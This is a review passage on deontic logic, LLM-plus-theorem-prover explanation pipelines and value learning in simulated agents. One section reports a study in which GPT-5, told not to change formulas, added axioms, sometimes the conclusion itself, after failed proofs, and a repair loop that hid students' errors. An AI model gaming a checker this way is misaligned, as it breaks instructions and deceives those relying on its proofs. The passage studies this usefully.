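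KD has trouble with duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. Suppose that a nurse ought to keep a patient's diagnosis secret. If she keeps it secret, she ought not to tell him that it has leaked, and if she leaks it, she ought to tell him. She leaks it. A natural translation is:

- O keep
- O(keep → ¬tell)
- ¬keep → O tell
- ¬keep

The first two lines give O¬tell, and the last two give O tell. But O tell implies P tell, which means ¬O¬tell, so the four lines contradict each other. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963.

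Dyadic deontic logics avoid the contradiction by attaching a condition to the obligation itself. O(tell / ¬keep) means that, given a leak, the nurse ought to tell the patient. Farjami and colleagues tested two of these logics. The first, DDLE, ranks possible worlds from best to worst, and O(q / p) is true if q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. The norms are now consistent because the nurse keeps the secret and reports no leak in the best worlds overall, and she tells the patient in the best of the worlds with a leak.

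In DDLE, however, the fact that she leaked the diagnosis doesn't produce a plain duty to tell him, because the best worlds overall contain no leak. The other logic, Carmo and Jones's DDL_CJ, separates what ought ideally to happen from what ought to happen once someone has broken a duty. This allows factual detachment, which derives an actual duty from a conditional duty and a settled fact.

### The treatment refusal case in two logics

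In KD, the explanation for treating the feverish patient might look like this:

- refuses → against
- saves_life → in_favour
- ¬competent → undercut
- Goal: O treat

The constants "against" and "in_favour" stand for the reasons not to treat and to treat, and "undercut" means that the reason not to treat doesn't count. The facts of the case make all three true, but nothing connects them to O treat. One more line would complete the proof:

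in_favour ∧ undercut → O treat

GPT-4o's first revision of the explanation came close to this line, but it also required the life-saving benefit to be the primary consideration, which the premises don't establish. The pipeline found no valid explanation of this case in KD, first-order logic or DDLE. A person can finish the KD proof with a single line, so the failure is stronger evidence of a weakness in the pipeline's search for premises than of a limit on what KD can express.

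Only DDL_CJ produced a proof. It represents the two reasons as conditional norms:

- O(¬treat / refuses)
- O(treat / saves_life)

Both conditions hold, so the norms point in opposite directions. GPT-4o's revision resolved the conflict by adding that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. In the formal version, this becomes:

O(treat / ¬autonomous)

The refusal was not autonomous, so the prover can detach an actual duty to treat. Farjami and colleagues present this as a success for the pipeline because the model expressed an undercut in a logic that wasn't designed for one.

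The proof is weaker evidence for the recommendation than it appears, because the added norm and one fact are enough to derive the conclusion without the principles of autonomy and wellbeing, or even the life-saving benefit. Anyone who doubted that the doctors should treat this patient would doubt the new norm for the same reason. The norm is also too broad, because it would require doctors to treat a feverish patient who had refused treatment in writing while competent.

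The revision also changes the explanation. In the original, the reason not to treat lapses, whereas "takes precedence" suggests that the reason still counts but is outweighed. GPT-4o's revision for DDLE said that a refusal that doesn't express an autonomous decision is not a valid reason against treatment. This states the undercut more accurately, but it didn't lead to a proof.

### The bioethics experiment

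The case belongs to a dataset of 103 problems called Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning (BENR). Of the 47 bioethical problems, 12 involve deriving a single reason from a principle, 3 focus on undercuts, 19 involve conflicts within or between principles, and 13 concern euthanasia. The other 56 test classical logic, common sense, default assumptions, and relations such as the one between obligation and permission. Farjami and colleagues make no claim about which moral verdicts are right because they are interested in the structure of the reasoning.

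The experiment paired two language models with each of four logics and allowed at most three refinements per case. The best combination, GPT-4o with KD, reached a valid explanation in 80 of 103 cases (77.67 per cent).

| Measure | First-order logic | KD | DDLE | DDL_CJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, GPT-4o | 39.8% | 77.7% | 51.5% | 74.8% |
| Valid explanations, DeepSeek | 42.7% | 76.7% | 60.2% | 61.2% |
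| Syntax errors, GPT-4o | 2.9% | 1.9% | 12.6% | 5.8% |
| Syntax errors, DeepSeek | 3.9% | 7.8% | 16.5% | 19.4% |

Farjami and colleagues describe a trade-off in which first-order logic rarely leads to malformed formulas but proves less. This fits the two dyadic logics, whose extra operators gave the models more chances to make mistakes. It doesn't fit GPT-4o with KD, which had both the fewest syntax errors and the most proofs. Syntax errors explain very little of the poor result for first-order logic. GPT-4o failed on 62 cases there, but its syntax error rate of 2.9 per cent amounts to only about three cases.

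The differences between types of problem are larger. For GPT-4o, the numbers of cases with a valid explanation were:

| Type of problem | Cases | First-order logic | KD | DDLE | DDL_CJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Common sense | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Default reasoning | 17 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Obligation, permission, necessity | 24 | 11 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
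| Bioethics | 47 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 39 |

First-order logic did best on the common-sense problems, though there were only ten of them. KD did best on obligation and permission, partly because many of those problems test relations built into KD. On the bioethical problems, DDL_CJ and KD both did far better than first-order logic. DDL_CJ was slightly ahead of KD with GPT-4o but slightly behind it with DeepSeek (31 cases to 32), so the experiment doesn't show which of the two suits bioethics better.

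That gap is hard to interpret because the formulas also differed in how much detail they kept. In first-order logic, the pipeline broke each sentence into events, agents and objects, as in the violin example, whereas in KD it could replace a whole clause, such as "the patient refuses the treatment", with one constant. Coarse formulas are easier to connect, since the model only has to reuse the same constant, but they discard more of the sentence. Running the problems in propositional logic, with equally coarse formulas and no deontic operators, would show how much of the gain comes from the logic of obligation.

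A more serious limitation is that the scoring counts every proof as a success, because each BENR case comes with an explanation that is supposed to lead to its hypothesis. A pipeline that could prove anything would therefore score 100 per cent. A better test would also have the pipeline try to prove the opposite hypothesis, for example that the doctors ought not to treat the feverish patient, and would count a proof of both as a failure.

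The study appeared in January 2026, but both of its language models dated from 2024. Current models would probably find more proofs, though they would not necessarily add better premises.

### Valid explanations and correct verdicts

*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Logic-Explainer, an earlier system that provides some evidence on how validity relates to correctness. Logic-Explainer explains why an everyday act is wrong by identifying the moral norm the act violates. GPT-3.5 proposes a violated norm and supporting facts. A solver then looks for a proof in the style of the programming language Prolog, working backwards from each possible violation to the facts. If the solver finds no proof, or the proof reaches a different norm, GPT-3.5 adds premises and revises its answer.

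The solver can match different words if their meanings are similar enough. For the statement "I crushed the frog", one rule reads:

violate_care_physical(X, Y) :- physical_harm(X), animal(Y)

Under this rule, an act violates the norm of physical care if it is a physical harm and affects an animal. GPT-3.5 supplied the facts that a frog is an animal, that crushing is a form of compression, and that compression is a pushing force. The solver then matched "pushing force" to "physical harm" with a similarity of 0.823, above the required 0.5. The conclusion is right, but the same link would also make nudging a cat off a sofa a violation. Readers can inspect every step of such a proof, and those who inspected this proof would probably reject it.

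Three people first labelled the violations in 166 easy and 145 hard statements from ETHICS, an existing dataset of moral judgments. The researchers then tested the system on these statements and compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning without a solver.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Logic-Explainer, no refinement | Logic-Explainer, three refinements |
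|---|---|---|---|
| Valid explanations, easy | 22.9% | 40.4% | 65.1% |
| Valid explanations, hard | 10.3% | 31.7% | 55.2% |
| Correct violation (F1), easy | 0.545 | 0.528 | 0.576 |
| Correct violation (F1), hard | 0.541 | 0.583 | 0.586 |

Refinement raised validity on the hard statements by 23.5 percentage points but barely changed the accuracy of the verdicts. People scored 0.834 on the same task. Validity can rise without accuracy because an explanation counts as valid when the solver and GPT-3.5 agree on the violated norm, even if they are both wrong. Refinement also reduced the share of valid explanations of easy statements that had redundant premises from 86.6 to 4.6 per cent, which makes the explanations much easier for a person to check.

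One published example is the statement "I left from the prison without checking out". The first explanation failed because it lacked a premise that this was disobedient. GPT-3.5 then added that leaving a prison without permission is disobedience towards the guards, and the solver accepted the explanation. But the proof depends on the assumption that the speaker lacked permission to leave. The statement doesn't mention permission, and the speaker could be a visitor who forgot to sign the register.

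### Premises added to complete a proof

Refinement can hardly avoid this risk, because it looks for whatever premise would make the proof succeed. Some of the premises it finds are true but unstated, like the one about violins. Others may be false. When Quan and colleagues tested Explanation-Refiner with GPT-4 and up to ten refinements, the share of valid explanations rose from 36 to 84 per cent on simple descriptions of scenes, from 12 to 55 per cent on short science explanations, and from 2 to 37 per cent on longer ones. To check for false premises, human evaluators judged whether the refined explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were factually correct. They also judged whether the explanations merely repeated the premise and hypothesis.

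The evaluators found false statements only in the short science explanations, and in only about 2 per cent of those. Most were overgeneralisations, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which overlooks snakes. Trivial explanations were uncommon but became more frequent as the material grew more complex. However, these questions had established answers that an evaluator could look up, unlike the question of whether wellbeing takes precedence over a confused patient's refusal. Farjami and colleagues didn't assess whether people would find the refinements in their own experiment natural.

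*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether newer models take shortcuts that look deliberate. The researchers asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean, another theorem prover, and prove them. They found no systematic cheating when the models did both tasks in a single pass. The models usually reported failure rather than force a proof, even after a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

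The results were worse when a first stage fixed the formulas and a second stage had to find the proof. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage, although its instructions said not to change them. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, those runs had taken more attempts than the others, which suggests that it added the axioms after a proof had failed. A program can catch such additions by comparing the formulas from the two stages.

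DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A careful translation needs a further premise linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the first sentence as though it already referred to the last summer Olympics, which made the premise identical to the conclusion. A second language model, used as a judge, missed the error. The prover could not detect it because the proof was valid.

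Automatic repair can also hide mistakes in the original reasoning. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into Lean and checks each step. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One cause was a loop that revised each formula until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's error even though the system had been instructed to preserve the student's meaning, right or wrong. When formalizing a hospital's policy, a similar loop might remove a contradiction before anyone noticed it.

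Unlike Kim and colleagues' second stage, the ethical pipelines permit new premises, so a program cannot treat every addition as an error. A person can still read the additions, because they appear in the English explanation. To make that review easier, the system could mark each added premise and rerun the proof without the original principles. If the proof still succeeded, as it would for the feverish patient, the reader would know that the recommendation depended on the new premise and not on autonomy or wellbeing.

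### Answering from rules with and without a solver

Written rules make it easier to measure whether a solver improves the answers, because many questions about them have a correct answer. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, collected 6,232 tasks on American tax law, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. A model could answer directly or translate the rules and facts into a Prolog program and run it. The researchers selected a hard subset of each domain for their main comparison. GPT-5.1 scored as follows:

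| Task | Measure | Direct answer | Prolog | Prolog, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate tax owed | Accuracy | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Calculate baggage fees | Accuracy | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Judge claims about tax law | F1 | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Decide immigration appeals | F1 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Answer questions on housing law | F1 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

Prolog improved results on the calculations and on housing law, but worsened them on claims about tax law. The immigration appeals subset has only 28 cases, and the difference there is well within the margin of error. Other models showed different patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, calculated tax correctly 41 per cent of the time without Prolog and 22 per cent with it.

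Worked examples produced the largest gains. On baggage fees, the reasoning model o3 scored 37.8 when it answered directly, 18.5 with Prolog alone and 90.8 with Prolog and examples. The baggage policy is the same in every case, so an example program may already encode much of what a new case needs. This suggests that a solver helps more when someone has already encoded the rules well than when a model has to encode them afresh for each question.

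With Prolog, the models also abstained more often and gave fewer wrong answers, because a program that doesn't run gives no answer. For decisions about patients, an abstention that sends the case to a doctor is much safer than a confident mistake. But programs that ran and gave wrong answers were still common.

### Policies turned into logic

Two systems from 2026 are the closest applied evidence for the approach because they encode a policy once and reuse it. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 turn each policy into an answer set program, a logic program that can handle defaults. For each new question, a smaller language model extracts the facts without seeing the policy, and a solver works out the answer. Nair and colleagues compared this method with giving the smaller model the whole policy and asking it directly.

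| Domain | GPT-OSS-120B, policy in the prompt | GPT-OSS-120B with solver | Granite-4.1 8B, policy in the prompt | Granite-4.1 8B with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Income tax | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Basketball transfer rules | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Workplace conduct | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The striking gain on airline fees mostly survived when the researchers reworded the questions or added distracting details. Some of it may come from Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than those that answered directly. Asking Claude Opus 4.7 the same questions without a solver would show how much. On the tax questions, all four of the smaller models that the researchers tested scored exactly 0.31 with the solver, although they differ greatly in ability. The most likely explanation is that the encoded tax rules they shared had a gap,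 which a model could not make up for by reading the facts more accurately. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their encodings were incomplete.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) applies a similar design to confidentiality agreements. The system turns each of a company's 95 guidelines into a logical rule and a set of yes-or-no questions. One rule flags contracts that allow more than ten days to confirm an oral disclosure in writing. When the language model finds that a clause allows 30 days, the solver flags it. The company's legal team verified the correct answers for all 95 guidelines on five contracts, 475 decisions in total.

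PolicyGuard's compliance decisions were correct 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent when the same language model judged compliance directly. Calling every clause compliant would have scored 86.5 per cent, so the F1 score for detecting violations is more informative. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 on this measure, and the best prompting method scored 42.9. PolicyGuard was also more consistent, giving the same answer in all ten repeated runs for 97 per cent of the decisions.

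Another comparison helps separate the benefit of clear rules from the benefit of logic. In repeated runs, direct prompting with the raw policy averaged 76.1 per cent. Adding a more precise English version of each rule to the prompt raised this to 84.4 per cent, and the full system reached 93.4 per cent. Nearly half the improvement came from stating the rules more clearly, without a solver. The logic contributed more to consistency. When Malik and colleagues required a correct answer in all ten runs, accuracy fell by 5.1 points with the clearer rules in the prompt, but by only 1.3 points with the full system.

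Checking an explanation against a policy is a narrower task than checking the decision itself. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) applies its checker for California's food assistance programme to 50 appeal cases. If an agency's stated reasons conflict with the encoded law, the solver identifies the provisions involved. The applicant can use this to challenge the explanation, but she may still be ineligible for another reason. Similarly, a failed proof in the treatment refusal case wouldn't show that the doctors should withhold treatment.

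These systems check compliance with a written policy, which is narrower than serving a value. Someone with authority can usually determine what the policy requires. A value also has to guide decisions that the policy doesn't cover, and is sometimes a reason not to follow it. For example, if a hospital requires a signed consent form before every transfusion, a solver can check each file for a signature. But a patient who signed without understanding the form has met the requirement without making an autonomous choice.

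The hospital could add a condition that the patient understood the form. This would bring its policy closer to the value, but a doctor or a language model would have to judge whether she understood. The workplace conduct results suggest that a solver may not help with such judgments. The workplace rules were simple, and the hard part was deciding whether an incident fell under them. The language models made that judgment with or without the solver, and adding it brought no consistent improvement.

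## Experiments with simulated agents that learn or obey explicit values

Researchers use simulated worlds to study sequences of decisions in which an early choice limits later ones. For example, a firefighter who enters a building before preparing her equipment may be unable to contain the fire later. In a simulation, researchers can give an agent exact values and test whether a program can infer them from the agent's behaviour. They can also test whether an agent follows explicit values or norms while pursuing another goal.

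The usual model is a multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, and the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state. It also has a reward vector, which gives one number per value for each action a in each state s:

R(s, a) = (R₁(s, a), …, R_m(s, a))

Suppose the two values are professionalism and saving lives. Evacuating people through a severe fire with little knowledge of the building might earn −0.5 for professionalism and 0.9 for saving lives, while preparing the equipment first might earn 0.8 and −0.1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a reward that is a single number. A total of 0.4 for the evacuation would not show that it served one value at the expense of the other.

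An agent's strategy determines which action it takes in each state, or how likely it is to take each action. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory.

### Learning what values mean and how much they matter

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add three definitions to this model:

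- The alignment function of a value v gives each trajectory τ a number, A_v(τ), for how well it serves v. In a sequence of decisions, this is the sum of v's rewards over all the steps.
- The grounding is the vector of all the alignment functions, G(τ) = (A₁(τ), …, A_m(τ)).
- An agent's value system is its ranking of the trajectories, which the researchers represent with a weight for each value.

All agents share the grounding, as in the architecture that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues proposed in 2025. An agent's score for a trajectory is found by multiplying the trajectory's alignment with each value by the agent's own weight for that value and adding the results. In the researchers' example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2.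 The city route's total is 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway's is −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is slower. Doubling the efficiency scores, as a smaller unit of time would, reverses the choice, so the weights can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the grounding.

Learning a value system involves two tasks. The first is to infer what each value means. Experts compare pairs of trajectories with respect to one value at a time, and a neural network learns an alignment function that fits their answers. This method, preference-based reinforcement learning, uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as the kidney study did. But here each comparison also records how much better one trajectory is, as a number y between 0 and 1 that the formula calculates from the two trajectories' true scores.

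The size of the difference matters because the values will later be weighted against one another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits these numbers perfectly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant. Any set of weights then ranks those trajectories the same way under the learned scores as under the true ones.

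People can't easily supply such precise numbers, so the researchers suggest asking them to rate trajectories on a scale and calculating y from the ratings. This would require raters to use the scale the same way for every value. If they spread their ratings for speed from 1 to 10 but kept those for safety between 4 and 6, the learned grounding would understate differences in safety, and safety would need a larger weight to compensate.

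The second task is to infer how much an agent cares about each value, and here the program only observes behaviour. It uses inverse reinforcement learning:

1. Start with a guess at the agent's weights.
2. Calculate the strategy that those weights would produce.
3. Compare how often that strategy and the agent take each action in each state.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat.

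Observation alone would be a poor way to learn the grounding. If an agent always takes action a, we can infer that it prefers a to b and to c, but not how it ranks b against c.

### Why many value systems fit the same behaviour

Even with a perfect grounding, behaviour may leave the weights uncertain. Suppose route A scores 0.9 on speed and 0.2 on safety, and route B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If w is a traveller's weight on speed and 1 − w her weight on safety, she prefers A when:

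0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w)

This holds when w is greater than 6/11, or about 0.55. Choosing A is consistent with a weight of 0.56, which treats the two values almost equally, and with a weight of 0.99, which almost ignores safety. If she always picks the route with the higher score, watching her choose A every morning for a year doesn't narrow this range any further.

Another choice can narrow the range. Suppose route C scores 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on safety, and route D scores 0.6 and 0.7. She prefers C only if w, her weight on speed, is above about 0.67, so if she takes D, w lies between 0.55 and 0.67.

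Correlated values make such informative choices rare. In a town where the fastest roads are also the safest, one route might score 0.9 on speed and 0.8 on safety while the other scores 0.4 and 0.3. Every traveller takes the first route, however she weighs speed against safety. A program could predict all of a traveller's journeys there and still be wrong about her first journey in a town where the fast road is dangerous.

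Inconsistent behaviour can be more informative than consistent behaviour. Suppose the traveller sometimes takes the worse route, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives her chance of choosing A from the difference in the routes' scores. With a weight of 0.56 she would choose A on about 50 per cent of trips, and with a weight of 0.99 on about 62 per cent, so her weight could be inferred from how often she chose A over enough trips. But this works only if her lapses follow the formula, and a real traveller may change her route because of roadworks.

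### Firefighters and Shanghai roads

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method in two simulated worlds. In the first, a firefighter deals with a fire in a high-rise building. The firefighter has seven actions, and the world has 1,200 states that describe conditions such as the intensity of the fire, the number of occupants and the firefighter's health. One value is professionalism, which favours good practice, such as containing a fire only with adequate equipment. The other is proximity, which favours saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. The true rewards follow rules that depend on the situation, which makes them fairly hard to learn.

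For each value, the network learned from 10,000 compared pairs of trajectories. The researchers then tried six sets of weights on 1,000 random pairs, and the learned grounding ranked 98.7 to 99.5 per cent of the pairs the same way as the true grounding. The inferred weights were within about 0.002 of the true ones.

The simulation also shows the size of the trade-off between the two values. Moving all the weight from proximity to professionalism raised the average score for professionalism from 4.26 to 4.89 and lowered the score for proximity from 3.51 to 2.91.

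The algorithm recovered the weights impressively well, but under favourable conditions. The simulated firefighters chose their actions at random, with probabilities that followed the formula the algorithm assumed, so how often they chose less preferred actions revealed how strong their preferences were. The algorithm also received the exact frequencies of their actions, calculated from their strategies, whereas with real people it would have to estimate them from a limited number of observations. At one minute each, 10,000 comparisons would also take an expert about 167 hours for a single value.

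The second world is a road network of 714 segments, based on part of Shanghai. Its three values are sustainability (low fuel consumption), comfort (which penalises faster roads) and efficiency (short travel time). The learned grounding ranked every test pair correctly. This was an easy test, because its three inputs were fuel consumption, comfort cost and travel time, and it only had to match each value to one of them.

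Inferring the weights was harder. The learned strategies matched the simulated drivers' behaviour exactly, but some of the inferred weights were clearly wrong. The results below give the weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency, in that order.

| True weights | Learned weights | Random pairs of trajectories ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
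| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |

The driver in the first row doesn't care about sustainability, yet the program estimated that sustainability had a weight of 0.15 for this driver. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute such errors to the fact that roads that save time also tend to save fuel. The average scores support this explanation. Drivers who cared only about efficiency used about 2 per cent more fuel than those who cared only about sustainability, who took about 1 per cent longer. Drivers who cared only about comfort used 22 per cent more fuel than the most sustainable drivers and took 13 per cent longer than the most efficient ones. The program could therefore recognise a concern for comfort but often confused efficiency with sustainability.

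A wrong weight wouldn't matter while the roads stayed the same. But if the city opened a fast road over a steep hill, the driver in the first row would ignore the extra fuel and take it, while a car using the learned weights might not. The researchers could see the error only because they knew the true weights. With real drivers, they would have seen only a perfect match in behaviour and might have trusted the explanation.

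The experiments compared results from the learned grounding with results from the true one but tested no other learning method, so they provide little evidence about whether a simpler method would have done as well.

### Value systems of whole societies

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues look for a small number of groups whose members share a set of weights. Their algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, adjusts the grounding and the groups' weights, and then repeats both steps. It is designed to find groups that represent their members well and differ clearly from each other.

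People now say only which option serves a value better, not by how much, so the program learns the grounding and the weights together. Suppose option X scores 1 on a first value and 0 on a second, Y scores 0 and 1, and Z scores 0.3 on both. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 rank X first, Y second and Z third. If Z scored 0.7 on the second value, the options would keep the same order on each value, but no weights could produce that overall ranking. A program that settled the grounding first might give Z the score of 0.7 and then fail to find weights for a person with that ranking.

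The data came from 388 Swiss train travellers, who each chose between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that three values guided them: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. With three groups, the average results over ten runs were:

| Main value | Travellers | Weights on time, cost and comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% |
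| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% |

Overall, the model matched 84.5 per cent of choices, compared with 80.7 per cent when everyone shared one set of weights. Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards matched only 75.0 per cent with a single group.

The groups also fit some facts that the program had not used. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time group but 9 per cent of the whole sample, which is plausible. Shoppers made up 16 per cent of the cost group and 8 per cent of the sample, but the cost group had only 38 people, so that is about six shoppers.

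It is less clear what "comfort" measures. Travellers never said which route they found more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where these two features disagreed, the definition allowed the program to rank either route higher. They suspect that this freedom helps explain why the program put almost all the weight on comfort in the single-group model. Some of the preference for comfort is probably real, because even if the model had matched all of those cases, it would have needed to match about 73 per cent of the rest to reach 80.7 per cent overall. But "comfort" may also reflect other reasons for choosing a route.

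An ordinary reward function that ignored the three values matched 96.4 per cent of choices, about 12 percentage points more than the three-group model. But its scores agreed with the researchers' definitions of the values about 50 per cent of the time or less, which is no better than chance. This is direct evidence, from real choices, of a trade-off between accuracy and readable values. It may overstate the trade-off, because the published figures appear to measure how well each model fits the choices it learned from, and a flexible network can memorise some of those. A test on new choices would give a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost.

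*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm, SVSL-P, learns a grounding, a set of groups and a strategy for each group. During training, it repeatedly has the simulated agents compare trajectories that its current strategies produce. The researchers tested it against SVSL, the earlier grouping method, which uses only a fixed set of comparisons, and PbMORL, an existing algorithm that also collects comparisons during training but does not learn groups.

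The experiments used a smaller version of the firefighter world, with 15 agents, and a driving world with 28 agents. In the driving world, a car has to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy roads (comfort). Hypervolume measures how good and how varied a set of strategies is across all the values, and higher is better.

| World and measure | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
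|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: preferences matched | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Firefighters: hypervolume (40.5 with true rewards) | 0 | 35.4 | 39.0 |
| Driving: preferences matched | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| Driving: safety comparisons matched | 68.2% | 75.0% | 88.3% |
| Driving: hypervolume (1.23 with true rewards) | 0.56 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

The first column shows that learned values can predict preferences well and still produce poor strategies. SVSL predicted 91.5 per cent of the firefighters' preferences in a separate test set, yet its hypervolume was zero, which means that none of its strategies scored above zero on both values. Training a strategy searches for trajectories with high learned scores, and it can find trajectories unlike any in the comparisons, for which those scores are wrong. Asking for preferences between trajectories that the current strategies produce corrects many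 of these errors.

SVSL-P's advantage over PbMORL is clearest in the grounding. In the driving world, the two had similar hypervolumes, but SVSL-P matched far more of the comparisons about safety. It also needs simpler feedback, because each agent answers only for its own values, while PbMORL can require preferences under any set of weights. SVSL-P's results still varied between runs, and in the firefighter world fewer than half of its groups' strategies lay exactly on the set of best possible trade-offs.

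SVSL-P also merged many value systems, finding only four to six groups among the 14 in the driving world. That may be a reasonable summary if the merged agents drive alike, but an agent with unusual weights could end up with a strategy designed for agents with different weights.

### Learning duties from judged cases

*GenEth*, by Anderson and Anderson, describes an older method in which a program builds ethical principles through a dialogue with ethicists, instead of learning a set of weights. Anderson and Anderson hold that explicit principles, determined by a consensus of ethicists, should guide autonomous systems.

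The input is a set of cases. Each case has two possible actions, a number for each duty showing how much better one action satisfies it than the other, and the ethicists' verdict. The simplified cases below are invented, and their numbers compare treating a patient who has refused treatment with withholding the treatment.

| Case | Difference in respect for autonomy | Difference in wellbeing | Verdict |
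|---|---|---|---|
| Feverish patient, life-saving treatment | −1 | +2 | Treat |
| Competent patient, life-saving treatment | −2 | +2 | Withhold |
| Feverish patient, cream for a mild rash | −1 | +1 | Withhold |

The program uses inductive logic programming, which searches for a logical rule that fits the examples. It might begin with "always treat", which gives the right answer in the first case but not in the other two. Requiring an autonomy difference of at least −1 excludes the competent patient, and requiring a wellbeing difference of at least +2 excludes the rash. The learned principle is therefore:

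treat if autonomy difference ≥ −1 and wellbeing difference ≥ +2

If a new verdict conflicts with the principle, the program can add a condition or an alternative rule. The finished principle agrees with every case the ethicists have judged, and anyone can read it. It also rules out some trade-offs that weights would allow, since no gain in wellbeing can justify treating the competent patient.

MedEthEx, an earlier system by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, dealt with a similar dilemma about patients who refuse treatment. The dilemma had 18 possible combinations of three duties: respecting autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. Four training cases were enough to produce a principle that covered the rest. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or seriously fail the duty to do good.

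Learning from four cases is efficient, but it was possible because there were only 18 combinations. A fourth duty with three levels would raise that number to 54. People also do the hardest part before the learning starts, when they choose the duties and decide that a fever reduces the harm to autonomy from −2 to −1.

In a test of GenEth's principles, ethicists agreed with the system's judgment on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 per cent. This result is encouraging, and unlike a simulation, the test compares the system's output with people's considered views. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often the ethicists agreed with each other, because no system could match all of them on questions where they disagree. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues raise the concern that the method assumes one set of preferences for everyone affected. A patient who values autonomy more than the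 ethicists do would get the same principle as everyone else.

### Norms that restrict an agent's moves

An agent can also learn an ordinary task while explicit norms restrict what it does. The standard test is a version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eats food pellets and avoids ghosts. At certain times Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for extra points, but in "Vegan Pac-Man" a norm forbids this.

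Noothigattu and colleagues, who introduced the vegan version, taught the norm by example. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), their system used inverse reinforcement learning to infer constraints from demonstrations of good behaviour, trained a strategy under those constraints, and combined it with one that pursues points. The norm is not written anywhere, so nobody can edit it directly.

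Neufeld and co-authors replaced the demonstrations with a normative supervisor, a program that checks the agent's moves against written norms. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) outlines how it works. The supervisor expresses the norms and the current state of the game in defeasible deontic logic, a deontic logic with default rules. The theorem prover SPINdle then determines which moves comply, and the agent picks the compliant move with the highest expected score.

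In Vegan Pac-Man, the supervisor prevents moves that would break the norm, so the agent gives up the points for eating ghosts. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* describes an alternative version that forbids any move that *could* lead to eating a ghost, given where the ghosts are. Because the ghosts also move, some of the forbidden moves would have been harmless, and Pac-Man sometimes waits or takes a longer route unnecessarily. With a less cautious encoding, the agent would lose fewer points but violate the norm more often.

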